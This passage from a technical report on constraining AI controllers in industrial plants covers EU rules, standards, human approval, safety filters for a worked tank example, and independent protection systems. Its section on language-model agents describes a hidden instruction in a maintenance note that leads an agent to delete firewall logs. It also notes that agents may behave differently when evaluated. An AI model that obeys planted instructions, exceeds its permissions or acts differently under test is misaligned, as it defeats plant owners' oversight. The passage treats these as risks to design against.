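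Yokogawa's two accounts also differ on whether the program changed. In 2023 the company said one benefit was that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. Its later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the maintenance. If it was a new version, the 35 days are evidence about a different program. An owner should record which version each piece of evidence comes from, and decide in advance which changes to the program or the plant require the program to return to an earlier stage.

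The most prominent later deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents now directly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas by absorbing them in a liquid called amine. As in Yokkaichi, the agents trained in a simulator and the plant kept its existing safety functions. The companies introduced the agents in three phases, one part of the unit after another, which let the engineers see how the agents affected one another before all of them were running. Initial results showed the unit using 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, with a detailed evaluation still under way.

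### European law and international standards

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will make some limits on AI in machines compulsory from 20 January 2027. It covers powered assemblies of linked parts, at least one of which moves. That clearly includes robot cells. It also includes the pumps on a distillation column, but not most of the column itself.

The regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act beyond a "defined task and movement space". For a robot arm, the movement space can be a volume that the arm must not leave, which a computer can check from the positions of the joints. The task is harder to check. A robot that stacks boxes can swing a box past someone's head while still doing its task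 within its own space. The rule also restricts a machine less when the manufacturer defines the task more broadly.

Other requirements matter most for controllers that continue to learn. Manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment and prevent any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. The machine must also be correctable at all times. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". The chiller program, which retrained every day, seems to fit the term, but a controller that learned in a simulator and no longer changes is a less obvious case.

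The law is much stricter when AI takes part in a safety function. According to a European Parliament summary, safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions must pass a third-party assessment.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, but lawmakers have postponed them. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that works on workplace safety standards, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in an annex to the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The annex includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it can cover a gas network but not an ordinary chemical plant. For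 high-risk AI in machinery, the requirements will be in the Machinery Regulation alone, and the European Commission has to draw them up. A company designing a robot cell now therefore knows the rules for January 2027 but not all of the later ones.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, grades AI by how a plant uses it. The top grade is for AI inside a safety function, and is divided depending on whether the AI can make the decision automatically. A separate grade covers AI that engineers use only while developing a safety system. Below these are grades for AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and for AI separated well enough to have no effect on it. For example, an energy-saving controller that sometimes pushes a reactor towards its trip limit has an indirect effect, because it makes the protection system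 act more often. The report also sorts AI by whether engineers can check it with existing safety standards, so a simple model may be acceptable in a role where a large neural network is not. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been developing it into a specification that will include them, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

### Permissions for language-model agents

A language model produces text, which other software turns into commands, and the owner can restrict the agent in that software. Each action the agent can request is called a tool. A tool that runs any script, or writes to any address on the control network, makes the other restrictions pointless. A narrow tool does one thing, such as reading a tank's level or requesting a new set point. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a list of approved tools and versions, and advise against letting agents change their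 own permissions.

Typed commands narrow the agent's choices further by requiring it to pick a device from a fixed list and give a number in a set unit and range. "Warm it up a little" fails the check, and so does 180 °C if the range ends at 85. The check doesn't cover the current state of the equipment, so a request for 84 °C passes even when the cooling pump is out for repair.

An agent may also have a permission that it should not use. The agencies describe an agent that installs software updates. Someone asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow this. In a plant, such an instruction could be hidden in a maintenance note that the agent reads while looking for something else. Among other remedies, the agencies suggest using separate agents for reading and acting. If the reading agent can pass on only requests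 of predefined types, a hidden instruction to delete a log can't get through, but a hidden instruction to request a temperature of 84 °C still can.

An owner can also require a person to approve each command. Each approval should cover one device and one value. It should also expire after a short time, because the plant may change before the agent acts. The agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This is sensible because an agent that misjudges how dangerous an action is will probably also misjudge whether to ask for approval.

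Even a short list of permitted actions can include a dangerous one. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment at KTH, a Swedish university, with a machine-learning agent that defends a plant's network against intruders. The agent was not a language model, but owners might give a language model similar permissions. It could choose to do nothing, reset one of three supervisory computers, reset one of two water-tank processes, or reset all the computers in the supervisory and control parts of the network at once. The researchers attacked a replica of the network for 14 days and trained the agent on the recorded traffic.

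The best version of the agent did almost as well as one that could see the true state of the network, although it relied on a model of how the attacker behaves. A reset can interrupt the plant, but the agent received only six counts of network traffic, so it could not check how full a tank was before restarting the process that controls it. The researchers left operational safety to future work, and their results measure only how well the agent handled intruders, not how its resets would affect a plant.

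A trial of any agent in a plant should report unsafe commands alongside completed tasks, and should count the commands the agent attempted separately from those that reached the equipment. Suppose one agent completes 95 tasks out of 100 and attempts four unsafe commands, all of which the software blocks, while another completes 85 and attempts none. The first agent is more useful as long as the blocking works, but less safe if it fails. Reporting only completed tasks, or only the unsafe commands that reached the equipment, would hide this tradeoff. ASD's ACSC warns that agents built on language models may behave differently during an evaluation, so even full results may make an agent look better than it is.

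### What human approval costs

Requiring human approval lets operators use knowledge the AI doesn't have, such as which pump sounded wrong this morning. CISA and its partners add that taking part in decisions keeps operators trained for emergencies. But approval takes time and attention, and operators may come to approve out of habit, which no longer protects anyone.

Delay in approving an action matters most when the plant is already in trouble. In the example reactor, an operator who takes two minutes to approve opening the water valve is in time if the cooling fails at 80 °C, but too late if it fails at 85 °C. A person walking towards the example robot covers its safe distance in 0.7 seconds, so nobody could approve a stop in time. Approval should therefore be required only for actions that make the plant less safe. For example, the AI might need permission to cut the reactor's cooling,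 but not to restore it.

The work of approving decisions grows with their number. The chiller program made one every five minutes, or 288 a day. At a minute each, approving them would take someone nearly five hours a day, to save around a tenth of the energy. The job would also go against two design principles in the European Union's Machinery Regulation: avoiding a work rate that the machine determines, and avoiding monitoring that needs lengthy concentration.

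Routine acceptance is harder to detect, because a bored operator and an attentive one leave nearly the same record. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous. At 288 recommendations a day, a dangerous one appears about every three and a half days. An operator who catches nine in ten of these approves a dangerous one about every five weeks. If boredom reduces the share caught to three in ten, the operator approves one about every five days. In both cases, the log shows that the operator approved more than 99% of the AI's recommendations.

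Even an attentive operator may not know which actions to refuse. In Yokkaichi, the staff said that the AI sometimes moved the valves in ways that people would never think of, and that they learned from watching it. If operators reject every unfamiliar action, they lose much of the AI's usefulness, but if they accept such actions on trust, they are hardly checking them. A simulator that shows the likely result of each proposal would give them a better basis for deciding than familiarity. Operators also need information that the AI doesn't share. If both rely on the same faulty thermometer, approval won't catch the error, which is why CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. Neither approval nor a ban helps when the AI fails to propose an action that is needed.

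These drawbacks are a reason not to require approval for every command, but they matter much less if only a few commands need it. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest sorting actions by their impact, their likelihood and how easily someone can reverse them. If only one chiller decision in 50 needed approval, the operator would see about six a day and could spend ten minutes on each, or about an hour in total. Approving every command makes more sense as a temporary stage, as in Yokkaichi, where it produced evidence about the AI before the AI took control.

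An owner who wants to rely on approval permanently should measure how well it works. Airports test baggage screeners by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray pictures and counting how many the screeners spot. A plant could similarly mix a few deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones, using software to keep them from reaching the equipment even if the operator approves them. The share of these that operators reject would give an estimate of the share of real mistakes they catch. The share of good recommendations they reject would show part of the usefulness lost by requiring approval.

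## Enforcing the limits while the plant runs

An operator can check only a handful of commands a day, so software has to check the rest before they reach the equipment. The simplest checks compare a number with a fixed range, while others predict what the plant will do next. A check that uses more knowledge of the plant can usually allow more of the safe actions, but it can also fail in more ways.

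A single tank is enough to compare the methods. Its floor area is 2 square metres, the liquid stands at 2.8 metres, and it must not rise above 3.0. The AI sets the inflow every 60 seconds, up to a maximum of 0.030 cubic metres per second. The outflow depends on users further down the line and varies between 0.010 and 0.014 in the same units, which apply to all the flows below. If $h$ is the level, $q$ the inflow and $w$ the outflow, the level a minute later is

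$$h' = h + \frac{60}{2}(q - w) = h + 30\,(q - w).$$

The AI outputs a command for an inflow of 0.025. The level would then reach 3.25 metres at the lowest outflow and 3.13 metres at the highest, so the software has to block the command. The inflow it allows instead depends on the method.

### Fixed bounds and rate limits

When a command falls outside a fixed bound, the computer moves it to the nearest end of the range or keeps the previous value. The bound has to be safe at every level, including 3.0 metres, where the liquid must not rise at all, so the highest safe bound is the lowest outflow, 0.010. This check needs no level sensor, so it still works if a sensor breaks. But when the users draw 0.014, the level falls by 12 centimetres a minute and the AI can't stop the tank from emptying in about 23 minutes. Most engineers would choose a higher bound and prevent overflow some other way.

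This check should accept only numbers inside the range, rather than reject numbers outside it. A fault in the AI's program can produce the special value "not a number". Every ordinary comparison with that value is false, so a test for "too high" lets it through.

A rate limit only delays an overflow. If the inflow is 0.012 and may change by at most 0.002 a minute, the AI can raise it to 0.014 in the first minute and 0.016 in the second, by which time the level could be 3.10 metres.

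### Removing choices before the AI selects

Masking removes the unsafe options before the AI chooses. Suppose the inlet valve has six settings, from 0 to 0.025 in steps of 0.005. The computer works out the highest level each setting could produce. A setting of 0.015 gives at most 2.95 metres, so it stays, while 0.020 could give 3.10 and is removed. The AI then picks the best of the four that remain.

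The advantage is that the AI makes the final choice, based on its objective. The software can also remove unsafe options after the AI has ranked them all, then take the highest-ranked one left, as De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen describe in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Either way, the computer may have to check every option, and the number of options multiplies with each extra valve.

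For a valve that can take any position, De Cooman and colleagues rescale the AI's output instead. The AI produces a number between −1 and 1, and the software scales that range to fit what is currently safe. In the tank, 1 would normally mean an inflow of 0.030, but at 2.8 metres it would mean 0.0167. This takes almost no computing, but it changes every command, including safe ones. The request for 0.025 becomes 0.0139, and a harmless request for 0.012 becomes 0.0067. If an AI learned without the rescaling, all its commands would be weakened whenever the tank was fairly full, so De Cooman and colleagues also apply it during training.

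### Moving to the nearest allowed action

Projection leaves safe commands alone and changes an unsafe one as little as possible. If $a_{\text{AI}}$ is the proposed action, the filter executes the action $a$ that solves

$$\min_{a}\ \lVert a - a_{\text{AI}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x, a, w) \in S \ \text{ for every } w \in W,$$

where $f$ predicts the next state, $S$ is the safe set and $W$ contains the outside events that the engineers have allowed for. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, build their filter around this problem.

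In the tank, "every $w$" means every outflow from 0.010 to 0.014, and the lowest is the worst case. The condition becomes $2.8 + 30(q - 0.010) \le 3.0$, so the filter allows an inflow of up to 0.0167. If the outflow were known to be 0.014 for the next minute, the filter could allow up to 0.0207. An inflow of 0.020 may therefore be safe and still fail the check. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a general property of such filters. A filter can verify only some of the safe actions, so it sometimes blocks a safe one, but it never passes an unsafe one as long as its model covers everything the plant can do.

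Projection has three weaknesses: the nearest allowed action may not be the most useful, the calculation may take too long, and there may be no allowed action.

Suppose two pipes feed the tank and the recipe calls for three parts of A to two parts of B. The AI asks for 0.015 of A and 0.010 of B, but the total has to fall to 0.0167. The nearest allowed action cuts both by the same amount, to 0.0108 and 0.0058. That is 1.86 parts of A to one of B instead of 1.5, which may ruin the batch. Cutting both in proportion, to 0.0100 and 0.0067, would have kept the recipe. Engineers can fix this problem by measuring distance differently. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that weighs each correction by how much it disturbs a walking robot's motion and footing, not by the size of the change in each motor. But even a well-chosen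 distance covers only the present step. An action slightly further from the request may leave the plant in a much better position ten minutes later.

The computing time depends mostly on the model. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, found a case in which it is negligible. They assume that the measurement to be limited responds linearly to the action, and that at most one limit matters at a time. If $c$ is the predicted measurement with no action, $g$ is its sensitivity to the action and $C$ is the limit, the answer is

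$$a = a_{\text{AI}} - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g^{\top} a_{\text{AI}} + c - C}{g^{\top} g}\right).$$

For the tank, $g$ is 30, $C$ is 3.0, and $c$, the level after a minute with no inflow and the lowest outflow, is 2.5. This makes $\lambda$ about 0.00028 and the inflow 0.0167, as before. The formula is exact for the tank but can be wrong when two limits apply at once or when the response is far from linear. In those cases, the computer has to search for the answer at every step. It has a minute to do this for a tank, but only 20 milliseconds for Mohnot and colleagues' robot filter, which runs 50 times a second.

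Limits can conflict and leave the AI no allowed action. Suppose the pump that feeds the tank overheats if the inflow drops below 0.012. Above 2.94 metres, no inflow satisfies both the pump limit and the level limit. With the outflow at its lowest, the tank passes that level within three minutes even if the AI keeps the inflow at 0.012 throughout. No filter can solve this, because the safe set is empty. The plant needs an overflow pipe on the tank or a bypass for the pump.

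A filter still has to send some command in that situation. Li and colleagues switch to a backup controller, which helps only if the plant is in a state the backup can handle. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which lets the filter break the limit but adds a penalty in proportion to the violation. In well-behaved problems, a large enough penalty makes the filter break the limit only when it can't keep it. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter to choose the action with the least predicted harm. When a humanoid robot using this filter was pushed hard beside boxes that represented a person, it gave up its balance and fell away from the boxes.

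### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how far the plant is from danger. It is a formula $b(x)$ that is zero or more in the states the engineers accept and negative outside them. The filter then limits how quickly this margin may shrink:

$$b(x_{\text{next}}) - b(x) \ge -\alpha(b(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a rule that engineers choose and that never permits a loss larger than the margin itself. The filter executes the nearest action that satisfies the condition.

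In the tank, $b$ is the gap between the liquid and the limit, now 0.2 metres. If the gap may shrink by at most half in a minute, the level may rise to 2.9 metres, which allows an inflow of up to 0.0133. In the worst case, the maximum inflow then falls to 0.0117 after one minute and 0.0108 after two, and the level approaches 3.0 metres without reaching it. If the gap may close completely in one minute, the barrier filter becomes the projection filter above and allows an inflow of up to 0.0167.

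The halving rule is stricter, so the level approaches the limit more slowly and there is some room for error. Suppose the outflow drops to 0.008, lower than the engineers allowed for. Under projection, the level reaches 3.06 metres in the first minute. Under the halving rule, it reaches 2.96 metres in the first minute and 3.04 in the second. This gives an operator one extra minute, which helps only if an alarm sounds.

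The hard part is finding a valid $b$. The gap works in this tank because the valve can shut quickly. If the valve could reduce the inflow by only 0.002 a minute, the same rule could require a cut that the valve couldn't make in time. At 2.0 metres the rule would allow an inflow of 0.0267, but a minute later it might allow only 0.0183. For moving machines, the formula usually has to include speed as well as distance. Schoellig and colleagues say that valid functions are generally difficult to construct for nonlinear systems and usually cover only part of the true safe set.

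A valid barrier can still cause other problems. Mohnot and colleagues cite earlier work in which barrier-based filters left a system stuck short of a target it could have reached safely. In other work they cite, the filter kept the protected quantity within its limit while other quantities went out of control.

### Checking that a way back exists

The projection used so far looks only one minute ahead, which is not enough for a slow valve. If the valve can reduce the inflow by only 0.002 a minute, the one-step filter still allows an inflow of 0.0167. A minute later the liquid may be at 3.0 metres with an inflow that can't yet go below 0.0147. The level then keeps rising until the valve has closed far enough, and peaks at 3.24 metres.

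A predictive filter avoids this by checking that a way back to safety exists before it accepts a command. It predicts the state the command would lead to, then looks for a series of further commands that stays within every limit and ends in a state known to be safe. If it finds one, it passes the command unchanged. If not, it looks for the smallest change to the command that makes such a plan possible. It also saves the plan, so if it can't find a new one a minute later, it carries on with the old one.

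For the slow valve, a state is known to be safe if the level is at or below 3.0 metres and the inflow is at or below 0.010, because the liquid can't rise any further. The highest inflow that still allows a return to such a state is 0.0142. The plan is to lower it to 0.0122, then 0.0102, then below 0.010. In the worst case, the liquid stops rising exactly at the limit. The highest allowed inflow is below 0.0167 because the valve is slow, not because the filter is cautious.

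A version that needs less computation, which Schoellig and colleagues call model predictive shielding, simulates one fixed fallback instead of searching for a plan, and checks whether that fallback would keep the plant safe. In the tank, the best plan is to close the valve as fast as possible, so both versions allow 0.0142. In a plant with several valves, the fixed fallback may fail where another plan would work, and the filter then blocks a safe command.

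Both versions need a safe state to aim for. Oh and colleagues tested a simulated car, which is safe once it stops. A chemical plant may have no equivalent state, as the explosion in First Chemical's idle column showed. Uncertainty also grows over a long plan. Because the outflow is unknown, the tank's level is uncertain by 12 centimetres after one minute and by 60 after five. A filter that doesn't account for its ability to adjust its actions later will therefore block many actions.

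### Calculating the safe set in advance

Reachability analysis does most of its computation before the plant starts. The computer divides the possible states into a grid and marks those that break a limit. It then marks every state from which no action is certain to avoid the marked ones, and repeats this until it finds no more to mark. The unmarked states form the safe set. For the tank with the slow valve, a state is a level and a current inflow. At 2.8 metres, an inflow of 0.012 is in the safe set, but 0.020 is not, because the valve can no longer close in time.

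While the plant runs, the filter only has to look up where a command would lead. Engineers usually let it intervene only near the edge of the safe set. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that a controller taken straight from the analysis is too cautious elsewhere because it never lets the safety margin shrink.

The difficulty is the size of the grid. With 100 values for each measurement, a grid of two measurements has 10,000 states and a grid of six has a trillion. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit of exact calculation at six continuous measurements, but the chiller program used 50.

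A coarser grid saves memory but blocks more actions. If the cells are 25 centimetres tall, a tank filled to 2.8 metres is in the same cell as one filled to 3.0, so the filter must treat both as full and allow only 0.010. With cells of 5 centimetres, it can allow 0.015. In *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, a master's thesis from Aalborg University, Brorholt (2022) found that a grid could become so coarse that no action from the starting point counted as safe.

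Recent methods replace the grid with a neural network, which can handle far more measurements but only approximates the safe set. Oh and colleagues used networks for a simulated robot with more than 40 measurements, and got strict guarantees only from the version that also simulated a way to stop. Zhang and colleagues also describe their filter as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts without a model of the plant. It learns one from data and trains a filter to avoid both failures and situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. As data accumulates, the predictions become more certain and the filter blocks less. The program needs some initial data and a definition of failure, and it aims for a high probability of safety over a limited time.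 This is attractive for a plant that nobody has modelled well, but the filter is strictest at first, in the situations where the AI has the most to learn.

### Switching to a simpler controller

In the Simplex design, which computer scientists developed in the 1990s, a complicated controller, such as an AI, normally runs the plant and a simple one stands by. A switch monitors the plant and hands control to the simple controller before the plant reaches a state from which that controller couldn't recover. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the switch, so they can replace or retrain the AI without repeating that work, provided the plant and its limits stay the same.

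The switch must act before the plant reaches the edge of the safe set. Switching at the edge works in theory, but a real computer checks only at intervals, and the plant may cross the edge between two checks. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated robot that updated its controls every 0.2 seconds. The robot hit an obstacle even though its model was exact, because the safe controller took over one step too late. Engineers often set a margin by trial and error, but Borquez calculates it by assuming the worst possible behavior from both the AI and the surroundings until the next check.

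For the tank with a fast valve, the worst the AI can do is request an inflow of 0.030 when the outflow is 0.010, which raises the level by 60 centimetres in a minute. A switch that checks the level once a minute must therefore take over at 2.4 metres, so the AI would have no control at 2.8 metres. A switch that checks every five seconds can leave the AI in control until 2.95 metres. Faster checking may therefore restore more usefulness than a better AI would.

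The switch can also check the AI's request before carrying it out. At 2.8 metres, it then leaves the AI in control if the request is for 0.0167 or less. A request for 0.025 still brings in the simple controller, which follows its own rules and may shut the valve completely. Krasowski and colleagues call this method "replacement". Although it is the crudest of the three methods, it gave better results on average than projection or masking on two simulated balancing tasks. Balancing suits it because a fallback that steadies the machine is also doing the job, whereas a fallback that shuts a tank's valve is not.

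### The most permissive supervisor

The ideal against which to judge these methods comes from a theory Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s. It describes a plant as a finite list of states and events, such as "the inlet opens" or "the level rises". A supervisor can disable some events, leaving the plant to follow any of the rest. Events the supervisor can't disable are called uncontrollable. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) describes the aim as keeping the plant within its specification without disabling any uncontrollable event.

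The computer finds the supervisor by first removing the forbidden states. It then removes every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed one, and every state from which the plant can no longer finish its job. It repeats these two removals until nothing changes. The supervisor disables only the events that lead into removed states. It is maximally permissive, because any supervisor that allowed more would let the plant break its specification or get stuck. Without the requirement that the plant can finish its job, a supervisor that disabled everything would count as safe, even though it would make the plant useless.

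The original theory has the same gap as a list of banned commands, because the supervisor can only forbid. Suppose a tank is either low, nearly full or overflowing, and its level rises by itself while the inlet is open. The supervisor can neither stop the rise while the inlet is open nor make the AI close the inlet. It can only guarantee that the tank won't overflow by never letting the inlet open, so the tank never fills. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, extend the theory so that the supervisor can force certain events to happen before others can. The supervisor can then let the AI open the inlet, and force it closed when the tank is nearly full. They prove that a maximally permissive supervisor still exists, and give an algorithm that computes it.

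Oh and colleagues' ideal filter is the equivalent for plants whose measurements vary continuously. They prove that training an AI with such a filter does not lower its eventual performance below that of the best safe controller. Practical filters fall short of this ideal. A barrier function or a coarse grid covers only part of the safe set, and a full calculation may take too long. Nobody has an exact model of a real plant, so engineers have to assume the worst about whatever they don't know.

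The tank example shows that missing information can reduce usefulness more than a poor algorithm does. With a fast valve and an unknown outflow, the projection filter already allows 0.0167, the most that any filter could, so a better algorithm wouldn't help. Knowing the outflow could raise the figure to 0.0207, or 24% more. A flow meter on the outlet would provide only part of that knowledge, because the users may cut back just after the reading.

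### Repeated overrides

If the AI has no information about the filter, it may keep repeating the same unsafe request. The result depends on how the filter responds. Suppose the outflow is 0.012 and the AI requests an inflow of 0.025 every minute. Under projection, the level rises to 2.94 metres and stays there, with the filter setting the inflow and the AI contributing nothing.

With replacement, control of the valve swings back and forth between the same AI and the fallback. At 2.8 metres, the fallback shuts the valve and the level falls to 2.44. The AI's request for 0.025 is now safe, so the filter passes it, the level rises to 2.83, and the filter shuts the valve again. The valve goes from closed to nearly fully open and back every couple of minutes, which wears it out and disturbs whatever supplies the tank. A common remedy is to return control to the AI only after the level has fallen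 well below the point of handover, or after a fixed time. The swings then come less often, but the AI spends longer without control.

Projection can also make machines with momentum swing back and forth. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) describes this in a small drone. The controller heads for the limit and the filter pushes the drone back. The next request looks safe, so the filter passes it, and the cycle repeats. The drone swung by an average of 16.3 centimetres from peak to peak. The swings can undermine the guarantee, because it relies on a model that engineers fitted to smoother movements and that may be wrong about rapid ones.

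Their remedy was to make the filter minimise its corrections over the next ten steps, not only the next one. The filter simulates the AI controller's upcoming commands and starts correcting earlier and more gently, which reduced the swings to 3.6 centimetres. This takes more computing and a reasonable prediction of those commands. They rejected two simpler remedies. A penalty on rapid changes also alters safe commands, and a limit on the size of each change needs careful tuning and does nothing about swings smaller than the limit.

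### Training with the filter or adding it later

The AI can also learn to stop making unsafe requests. Brorholt compared using the filter during training with adding it afterward, on two small simulated problems. An AI trained with the filter often performed as well as one with no filter, or better. Adding the filter afterward still enforced the limits but sometimes reduced performance a lot, because the AI had learned a strategy that relied on actions the filter blocked.

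Training with the filter doesn't necessarily end the overrides. Whether the AI's command is 0.025 or 0.030, the tank receives 0.0167 and the score is the same, so training doesn't push the AI toward lower commands. Krasowski and colleagues found that training improved when they subtracted a penalty each time the filter intervened. A penalty doesn't show where the limit is, so Mohnot and colleagues also gave their robot controllers the filter's description of the nearest limit, including which changes would move the robot away from it, and a record of recent corrections.

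They tested each part in simulation on two existing controllers for humanoid robots. Just training with the filter on roughly halved the size of its corrections, compared with further training without the filter. The full method reduced them by another 59% for one controller and 29% for the other. Giving the controller information about the limit helped more than the penalties did.

They then had a real robot reach towards a basketball that the filter told it to avoid. With the first controller and no filter-aware training, the robot thrashed so violently that operators had to stop it in five of ten trials, but with the full method they never had to stop it. The second controller needed no emergency stops with or without the new training, which raised its average error in following the intended movement from 5.5 to 12.2 centimetres. Adding a filter late can therefore cause thrashing, though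 it doesn't always, and training the robot to prevent it can reduce usefulness.

An AI that has always had a filter may also never learn to avoid danger on its own. In the tank, it may command 0.030 at any level because doing so has never caused harm. If the filter fails, the AI is more dangerous than one that learned caution. Counting attempted commands separately from those carried out, as in trials of language-model agents, would reveal this problem. Engineers should retrain or retest the AI when they change the filter, because it has learned to work with the old one.

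### How the mechanisms compare

The table gives the inflow that each mechanism would allow in the tank at 2.8 metres, with a fast valve unless noted otherwise. The comparison of barrier functions, predictive filters and reachability follows Schoellig and colleagues. Most of the recent evidence comes from robots and simulations, so the filters' computing loads and guarantees are better established than their performance in chemical plants.

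| Mechanism | Model needed | Strength of guarantee | Computing load while running | Permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds | None to enforce; a worst case to choose them | Certain for the command; for the plant only if the bounds suit every state | Negligible | Low: 0.010 |
| Rate limits | None to enforce | Certain for the size of each change only | Negligible | Varies: 0.014 if the inflow was 0.012, with no protection against overflow |
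| Masking | Prediction of each option's result | As good as the prediction | Grows with the number of options | High with fine steps: 0.015 in steps of 0.005 |
| One-step projection | Prediction one step ahead, with bounds on the unknowns | Strict if the model is right and the target set is truly safe | Negligible for simple models, otherwise a search at each step | High: 0.0167, or 0.0207 if the outflow is known to be 0.014 |
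| Control barrier function | Plant model and a valid barrier formula | Strict if both are right | Low | Set by the rule: 0.0133 if the gap may halve |
| Predictive filter | Plant model, bounds on its errors and a known safe state | Strict if all three are right | High, especially for nonlinear plants | High: 0.0167, or 0.0142 with a slow valve |
| Reachability analysis | Full plant model with few measurements | Strict if the model is right and the filter allows for time between checks, as Borquez does | Low, after a very large calculation in advance | Highest on a fine grid: 0.0167, but 0.010 with cells of 25 cm |
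| Learned filter | Data or a simulator | Usually statistical, as with Eisele and colleagues | Low to moderate | Depends on the data; can improve as it accumulates |
| Simplex switch | Enough to know where the simple controller can recover | Strict if the simple controller and the switch are right | Low | Low with slow checks: no AI control above 2.4 m if it checks once a minute and ignores the request |

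## Keeping a protection system that does not depend on the AI

Most filters in the tank example need a level reading, and they usually take it from the same sensor as the AI. Suppose that sensor sticks at 2.4 metres while the real level is 2.8. One-step projection would allow the maximum inflow of 0.030, and with an outflow of 0.012 the liquid would reach 3.34 metres a minute later. The operator's screen would still show 2.4 metres. Only a device that doesn't use the stuck sensor can prevent the overflow.

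### Separate sensors, logic and valves

The simplest such device is an interlock, which might keep a robot from starting while the gate to its cell is open. A safety instrumented system also acts on its own when a reading passes a fixed trip point. In the tank, a float switch at 2.9 metres could cut the power to a second inlet valve, which a spring would close. The level can rise by at most 60 centimetres a minute, so the valve would have at least ten seconds to close before the liquid reached 3.0 metres.

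The protection system's sensor, logic and valve all need to be separate from the ones the AI uses. A separate sensor helps when the AI's sensor sticks, and separate logic still works when the AI's computer crashes or an intruder takes it over. A separate valve can still close if the AI's valve has jammed open. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that interlocks and emergency stops should keep working if the network or the software that coordinates AI agents fails. Koelemij would also bar the AI from changing trip settings, altering shutdown logic or bypassing a safeguard.

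Independent protection reduces the range in which the plant can operate. To avoid tripping the float switch, the tank's filter now has to keep the liquid below 2.9 metres instead of 3.0. At 2.8 metres, this cuts the highest inflow the filter can allow from 0.0167 to about 0.0133. But the protection can make an AI usable where it otherwise wouldn't be. *Physical AI* notes that a wrong output need not cause harm if independent safeguards can block it. Most factory robots follow fixed programs and can't adjust when the quality of the material varies. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for Hitachi so that AI could control industrial robots.

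### Safety integrity levels

The general standard for such systems is IEC 61508. Process plants use a version called IEC 61511, and machinery has its own standards. According to the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*, the standard defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs, with SIL 4 for the highest risks. For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities:

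| Level | Average chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

A robot cell may need its protective stop many times a day, so engineers rate the stop by dangerous failures per hour rather than per demand. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* cites a Siemens emergency-stop design whose button and safety controller together have about six dangerous failures per billion hours, or roughly one every 19,000 years. That figure doesn't cover how the robot responds to the stop. Cutting the power stops an ordinary arm, but it may make a walking robot fall over.

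A low failure rate isn't enough to earn a SIL. The designers must also follow strict procedures for specifying, building and testing the system, because programming mistakes, unlike failures from wear, don't occur at random. A SIL applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a draft of the standard's next edition that the British standards body BSI put out for comment, notes that engineers can apply the standard to one part of a function but can't get a final SIL for that part alone.

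### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, which often follows a HAZOP, has been in general use since a textbook appeared in 2001, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), a paper by two of its originators. Analysts take one cause and one consequence at a time, estimate how often the cause occurs, and multiply by the chance that each protection layer fails:

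$$f = f_0 \times P_1 \times P_2 \times \dots \times P_n$$

They then compare the result with the frequency the company will tolerate. In the example reactor, suppose the cooling fails once every ten years, the operator fails to restore it in time after one alarm in ten, and the automatic trip fails one time in 100. The reactor then overheats $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If that is the company's limit for this accident, the plant just meets it.

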